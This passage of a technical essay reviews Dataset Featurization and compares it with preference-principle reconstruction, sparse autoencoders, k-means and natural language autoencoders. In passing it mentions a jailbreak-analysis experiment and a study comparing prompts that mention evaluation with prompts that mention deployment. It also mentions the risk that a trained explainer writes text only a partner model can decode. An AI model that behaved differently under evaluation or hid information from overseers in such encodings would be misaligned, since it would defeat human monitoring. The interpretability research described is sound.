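Overfitting may explain the drop. To measure robustness, Dataset Featurization trained two preference models on separate parts of the data, used one to pick the best of several responses, and checked how far the second model's score for that response fell below the first's. The automatic features gave smaller gaps than the hand-written ones on SHP and similar gaps on HH-RLHF. The most robust SHP model used only five features, probably because the SHP choices are noisy and a model with more weights can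 fit the noise. A short list of features may therefore work better for picking good responses, and not just predicting votes.

The weights are easy to inspect but not always to interpret. On HH-RLHF, the largest were 0.283 for "includes educational content" and −0.215 for "implies a misunderstanding". The second feature could describe a response in which the assistant misunderstood the user or one in which it pointed out the user's mistake. On SHP, the largest weight was 0.217 for "conveys surprise or unexpectedness".

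### Predicting a text and predicting a choice

Bravansky and colleagues call the extraction of these features "fully automated and unsupervised". This is mostly true of the search, which never checks whether a feature predicts a choice, but the experiment used human choices at two other points. The sample contained only responses that people had preferred, and the final model's weights were fitted to human choices. The experiment therefore shows that features found mainly without labels can be useful in a supervised model, but it doesn't show that the method can discover what people prefer without preference labels.

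A more basic problem is that a feature can help a model predict a text without having anything to do with why people liked it. Suppose a user asks which kettle to buy. "Is about a kitchen appliance" makes both responses easier to predict, but it is true of both, so the difference in ratings is zero and the feature can't affect the predicted choice. If one response gets the price wrong, the error may decide the choice, but it changes only a token or two, so a feature describing it would barely lower the perplexity of a long response.

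The sampling makes this worse because GPT-4o compares preferred responses only with one another, not with the rejected ones. If nearly all preferred responses are accurate, accuracy doesn't distinguish them, so GPT-4o is less likely to propose it as a feature. The results are consistent with this. On HH-RLHF, factuality had the third-largest weight among the hand-written qualities, but none of the ten automatic features with the largest weights is a plain statement about factual correctness.

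The features still worked fairly well because some properties, such as structure and level of detail, affect both the wording of a response and people's choices, and a list of 50 features will probably include several of these. A comparison with 50 features drawn at random from the candidates would have shown how much the perplexity search contributed, but Bravansky and colleagues report no such test for preferences.

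### Choosing principles by their fit to the choices

Inverse Constitutional AI, the method that inspired the clustering step in Dataset Featurization, addresses the problem directly. Its name refers to Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, a "constitution", and a model uses it to judge responses. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgements and look for the principles:

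$$\arg\max_{c}\;\mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n.$$

Here p_o is the original choices, and p_M(c) is the choices a language model M makes when it follows the constitution c, which may contain at most n principles. Findeis and colleagues also call this reconstruction, but they reconstruct the choices rather than the texts, which Bravansky and colleagues reconstruct.

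Given a pair of responses and the human's choice between them, a language model proposes principles that could explain the choice. After clustering removes near-duplicates, a model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second or neither. The program discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or are wrong more often than right. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes. A principle that is right on 54 pairs and wrong on 36 scores 18, so it ranks above one that is right on 14 and wrong on 1, which scores 13.

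The clearest test used AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between responses, with every choice reversed. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution learned from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of choices on new pairs. In a larger run with 324 training pairs, agreement was 34% without a constitution and 61% with one. On the original choices, the constitution did not improve agreement, because GPT-4o already agreed with people quite well. Removing the steps that test and filter principles hurt performance more than any other change, which is good evidence that checking principles against the choices matters.

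The principles can also reveal biases. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots, the principle "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted the winner 57.1% of the time. Using a later toolkit, *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) similarly found that structured formatting and verbosity were the traits most strongly associated with winning in their general Chatbot Arena data. These are correlations, so people may not have chosen longer responses because of their length.

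Later work shows that it is hard to extract more from preference data. The original method tends to produce principles that are too specific, such as one about a user's interest in a particular hot sauce. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) asked for more general principles and grouped similar pairs before proposing any. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs where one response had a much higher rating. On ordinary pairs from the harmlessness part of the HH data, it stayed at about 60.7%, only 4 points above a constitution of irrelevant principles such as preferring cats to dogs. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), by contrast, readable scoring rules learned from as few as 70 preference samples matched or beat fully trained preference models.

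*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tests filtering out weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones. This raised average accuracy over three datasets and six model set-ups only from 64.5% to 65.5%. The paper also finds that a list of principles doesn't fully determine a decision. With the original principles, a language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote among the principles on just 73% of pairs. A linear preference model like that of Bravansky and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because its weights specify how to combine the features.

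Clifford and colleagues also found that when two different models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured only 72% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of the same model. This finding applies to Dataset Featurization too, because it also relies on a language model to interpret each statement.

Even a principle that fits people's choices may not be the reason for them. In an example from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026), a user writes a sentence full of nonsense words, both responses politely ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one. A model's explanation might be that people want more detail, but the annotator wrote that the shorter reply sounded dismissive. *Beyond Preferences* therefore derives principles from people's stated reasons and adds general values that people describe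 separately. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one from Inverse Constitutional AI, although models trained on the two scored about the same on benchmarks.

A language model can also compare texts in pairs, without human choices. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask a language model how two items differ and which has more of each quality it mentions. A statistical model then combines the answers into a score for every item on every quality. It assumes that the language model is more likely to mention a quality when the difference is large, and it corrects for any tendency to favour the item shown first. On 200 synthetic cover letters, the method recovered all the qualities that the researchers had planted as targets, while asking a model directly for features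 missed some and conflated others.

Neither Bravansky and colleagues nor Arnaudo and colleagues select features by their fit to human choices, but pairwise comparison focuses on differences between items, which a preference model needs. Bravansky and colleagues compared their features only with the hand-written qualities and didn't run Inverse Constitutional AI on HH-RLHF or SHP. The accuracy figures for the two methods come from different data, so they don't show which way of selecting features better predicts people's choices.

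## How it compares with clustering and sparse autoencoders

Bravansky and colleagues didn't test their method against a separate clustering method. The "Clustering" row in their results is a stage of their own pipeline. The closest they come is the jailbreak experiment, which compares their features with WildTeaming's clusters, but the two lists differed greatly in length.

"Dataset Featurization" also does not compare its method with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many parts, each ideally standing for one concept. Researchers built SAEs to study language models, and some now use them to describe datasets.

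No later study appears to have filled either gap. Arnaudo and colleagues compared their pairwise method with asking language models directly for features, much as Bravansky and colleagues had done, so their result doesn't show how Dataset Featurization ranks against clustering or SAEs. For now, the methods can be compared only by how they work and by separate tests of each.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

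When a language model reads a text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token. These activations carry information about the token and the text before it, but a single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. An SAE re-expresses the activations of one layer through a large set of units:

1. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list a, with one entry per unit. In a common version, a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
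2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec. Each unit has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active units.
3. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt activation accurate while keeping few units active. A classic loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i ,$$

where a larger λ pushes more entries of a to zero. Some newer SAEs keep only the largest entries instead.

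4. The units have no names at this point, so a language model writes them afterwards. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use labels from a model that saw ten phrases that activate a unit and ten that don't. (This is a different Jiang from the author of WildTeaming.)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three units: one for kettles, with direction (1, 0), one for complaints, with direction (0, 1), and one for complaints about kettles, with direction (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first two units to 3 and 4 rebuilds the activation exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Using just the third unit, set to 5, also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of 5λ. The combined unit has the lower penalty here, so sparsity doesn't guarantee one simple concept per unit.

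K-means is roughly a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that can use only one unit at a time. The forum user stefanhex reports in *stefanhex's shortform* that k-means explained 72–87% of the variance in a model's activations, while SAEs often explain more than 90%. A single cluster average thus captures most of the variation, but k-means can't represent a text as both a complaint and about a kettle unless one cluster stands for that combination.

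### The four reviews under each method

K-means with two clusters would probably split the first section's four reviews only by product. An SAE would give each review thousands of numbers, one per unit. Jiang and colleagues take each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text, so one disappointed phrase is enough to activate a unit for disappointment. That unit could then be active for both complaints, even though they concern different products. Length is harder to recover, because the maximum doesn't record how often a unit was active. The units also aren't ranked, so the analyst would need a rule for choosing which to read.

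Dataset Featurization would return a short list of features, ranked by how much each helps Llama predict the reviews. The list would probably include "is about a kitchen appliance" and "expresses a complaint". "Is several paragraphs long" might come last or not appear at all, since a review's length has little bearing on most of its words.

The main difference is that an SAE reconstructs a model's activations, while Dataset Featurization reconstructs the text. An SAE's labels play no part in its training, so a misleading label doesn't raise the loss. Dataset Featurization puts its statements in Llama's prompt and won't select one that is too vague to help Llama predict the text. This tests the words the analyst will read, though people may not understand them as Llama does.

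| | K-means on embeddings | SAE | Dataset Featurization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per text | One cluster | Many units | Any number |
| Size of the description | Analyst sets the number of clusters | Fixed in training, often tens of thousands of units | Analyst sets a maximum, 50 in the main tests |
| Level of detail | Usually topic | From single words to broad concepts | Mostly whole-text properties shared by at least 5% of texts |
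| Cost of adding a text | One embedding | One pass through a model and the SAE | A language model judges every feature |
| Access to a model | Embeddings only | Usually internal activations | Token probabilities |

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but reusing it takes little. Dataset Featurization needs no training, but it has to run its search again for each new dataset. Labelling another text with an existing list of 50 features takes five language model calls, at ten features per call.

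An SAE can be trained on ordinary text embeddings instead of a language model's internals. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) trains SAEs on embeddings of Reddit posts from OpenAI's embedding model, then averages each unit's activation by day to follow themes over time. Jiang and colleagues use SAEs to study chatbots without needing the chatbots' own internals, by passing every text through one "reader" model, whichever model wrote it.

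### Using an SAE to describe datasets

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* runs texts through Llama 3.3 70B and an existing SAE with 65,536 units from the company Goodfire. Labels were available for 61,521 units. Jiang and colleagues suggest the other labels may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, this SAE would be a poor choice for studying jailbreaks, one of the main uses of Dataset Featurization.

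They tested four tasks: finding differences between datasets, finding correlations, clustering and retrieval. To find differences, they counted how often each unit was active in each dataset and looked for the largest gaps. On film descriptions sorted by genre and responses written in different tones, GPT-5 compared the top five units with the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some labels were still far off. For an "imaginative" tone, the top unit was about groups gathering to share stories.

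They also compared Grok-4's responses with those of nine other models. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question more often than any of the others, by 20 percentage points. On average, the SAE's proposed differences were larger than those from two language-model baselines, and it used fewer tokens:

| Comparison | SAE | Language model, then summary | Language model, then clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
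| Three recent models against nine others | 3.5M | 25.3M | 27.5M |
| A fine-tuned model against its base | 0.7M | 1.7M | 1.3M |
| Prompts mentioning evaluation or deployment against none | 7.4M | 15.4M | 13.3M |

The saving ranges from about 1.8 to 7.9 times, which the paper rounds to 2 to 8. It is largest in the first row because the SAE's output for a response can be reused in every comparison, while the baselines have to process the responses again.

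These baselines prompt a language model to describe how pairs of responses differ, then summarise or cluster the answers. Neither selects features by reconstruction, so the table doesn't show how an SAE would compare with Dataset Featurization. The perplexity search would probably take more compute, but it might produce a better list of features.

For correlations, the paper measures how often two units are active in the same texts, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

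$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)} .$$

The normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of two units is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always occur together. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 40 are full of emojis, and all 10 Croatian texts are among the 40. If the two traits were independent, we would expect only 0.4 texts to have both, and the NPMI is 0.70. Jiang and colleagues keep high-scoring pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

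Researchers planted three correlations in a collection of 1,000 texts: Croatian text with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) method recovered them. A language model that read the whole collection found them inconsistently when the researchers shuffled the texts. But the SAE has more than two billion possible pairs of units, so someone still has to look through the top results.

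At its default settings, Dataset Featurization would drop the feature "is in Croatian" before the search began, because 10 texts in 1,000 is 1%, below the 5% cutoff.

An analyst can also steer clustering on an SAE's output. To group texts by tone, for example, the analyst can cluster on only the units whose labels concern tone, which might separate the complaints from the praise in the four reviews. In early tests by the same team, this worked on synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and style, but it failed to recover the human labels for sentiment and emotion in tweets.

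SAE methods can also use labels when selecting features. HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method by Movva and colleagues, selects units that predict a label and turns their descriptions into hypotheses. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, also from 2025, applies SAEs to preference data. This approach suits predicting choices better than the perplexity search, which ignores the choices when it selects features.

### How reliable the units are

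SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, and *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a training method to make the features more stable. Two runs of Dataset Featurization can also produce different features. An analyst who always uses the same published SAE works with the same features each time, but they are only one of several possible sets.

The units active on a text also don't behave like a simple list of its properties. If they did, adding "yellow" to "shovel" would turn on more units without turning off those for "shovel", since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that sufficiently wide SAEs behaved this way on synthetic data with known features. But on real phrases with up to five adjectives, some of the noun's original units turned off, and the changes did not match human judgements of how far the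 concept had changed.

Bolik and colleagues also compared the units with human categories such as "bird". Overlap between sets of active units recovered the categories no better than the model's ordinary activations did. The overlap was also almost unrelated to how typical people consider each member of a category (they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example). The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M. Dataset Featurization should have less trouble with added details, since GPT-4o judges "is about a kettle" from the whole review, but nobody has run the same test on it.

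Many units also track surface details. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a unit that responds to the word "wait" both when a writer abandons a plan and when someone is asked to wait by an entrance. When they trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single-token activations, the share of units that stood for a high-level concept rose from 17.2% to 34.8%. After they removed verbal cues such as "wait", the passage-level SAE still detected 66% of the cases where the reasoning backtracked, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

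This lends some support to describing texts at a larger scale than the token, as Dataset Featurization does. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so a feature about formatting or stock phrases can score well if it makes many tokens easier to predict.

Labels add another source of error. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a label based on example texts describes what the examples share, which may differ from what the unit represents. Collecting the examples also means running a model over a large corpus for every new SAE. Meng, Guo and colleagues instead trained a language model to write the label from the unit's direction alone. The best version's labels agreed with the existing ones for 56.1% of a broad sample of well-labelled units. The existing labels came from example texts, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a label is right.

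### Is it a natural-language PCA?

A simpler method clusters features listed by a language model, without using activations or a perplexity search. Its developers, who thought of it as a "black box SAE", split 100,000 chat transcripts into user turns, the model's thoughts and its responses. A language model listed 10 to 20 notable features of each piece. They then clustered the features by their embeddings and had a model name each cluster, which gave about 20,000 features.

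Dataset featurization gives higher-level features than an SAE and clearer reasons why a feature applies, and it needs only the transcripts. But it costs more to run, and its features can't be used to steer the model because they don't correspond to directions in its activations. The features also predicted behaviour poorly. When the developers tried to use features of the user's messages to predict common features of the thoughts and responses, most attempts failed, and the successes were mostly obvious, such as Portuguese in the prompt predicting Portuguese in the response.

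The method does not identify the most informative of its 20,000 features. In response, a commenter suggested prioritizing them with the perplexity score from Dataset Featurization, which the commenter described as work done with mentees and compared to a natural-language form of principal component analysis (PCA).

PCA describes numerical data with a few new axes. The first captures as much of the variance as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains while staying at right angles to the earlier axes. Dataset Featurization similarly selects the most useful feature first, then selects each later one for what it adds to those already chosen. Given the same candidates, the first ten features in a list of 50 are the same ten that the search would have returned with a cap of ten. K-means doesn't have this property, since the clusters from a run with ten clusters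 are generally not among those from a run with 50.

The analogy with PCA fails in two ways. First, PCA's first ten axes are also the set of ten that rebuilds the data with the least squared error. The perplexity search doesn't guarantee that its first ten features are the best set of ten, as the gift feature example showed.

The features can also overlap. Suppose a dataset has a perplexity of 10. On its own, "is about a kettle" would lower it to 7 and "is about a kitchen appliance" would lower it to 7.2, while the two together would lower it to 6.8. The search picks the kettle feature first, which lowers perplexity by 3. The appliance feature then lowers it by only 0.2 more and may end up far down the list or off it, although it would have come first if GPT-4o had never proposed the kettle feature. A low rank in Dataset Featurization may therefore mean only that the search had already picked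 a similar feature. PCA's axes are uncorrelated, so the variance each one explains can be added up without this problem.

### Reconstructing activations through text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders combine parts of both approaches. They reconstruct activations, as an SAE does, but the information has to pass through ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the second tries to recover h from z alone. Training minimises the average of

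$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where AR is the second model. The trained systems explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the second model always guessed the average activation.

The explanations helped to diagnose why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. The explanations can also be wrong about the text, for example by naming a king who is not mentioned in a passage about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens. In Dataset Featurization, GPT-4o can also misjudge whether a text has a feature, but an analyst can check a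 feature such as "expresses a complaint" by reading the review.

A natural language autoencoder writes a new explanation for each activation, whereas Dataset Featurization applies the same list of features to every text. To find out what share of a set of reviews are complaints, an analyst using the autoencoder would have to sort its explanations into categories.

The two methods also use the reconstruction score differently. Dataset Featurization uses it only to filter statements that GPT-4o has already written, and doesn't train GPT-4o on the result. Anthropic's method trains the writer to score better, which could produce better descriptions than any in a fixed pool. But because the score doesn't reward readability, this training could also produce text that only the second model can decode. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on ordinary summaries and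 then penalise the writer for drifting too far from its starting point.
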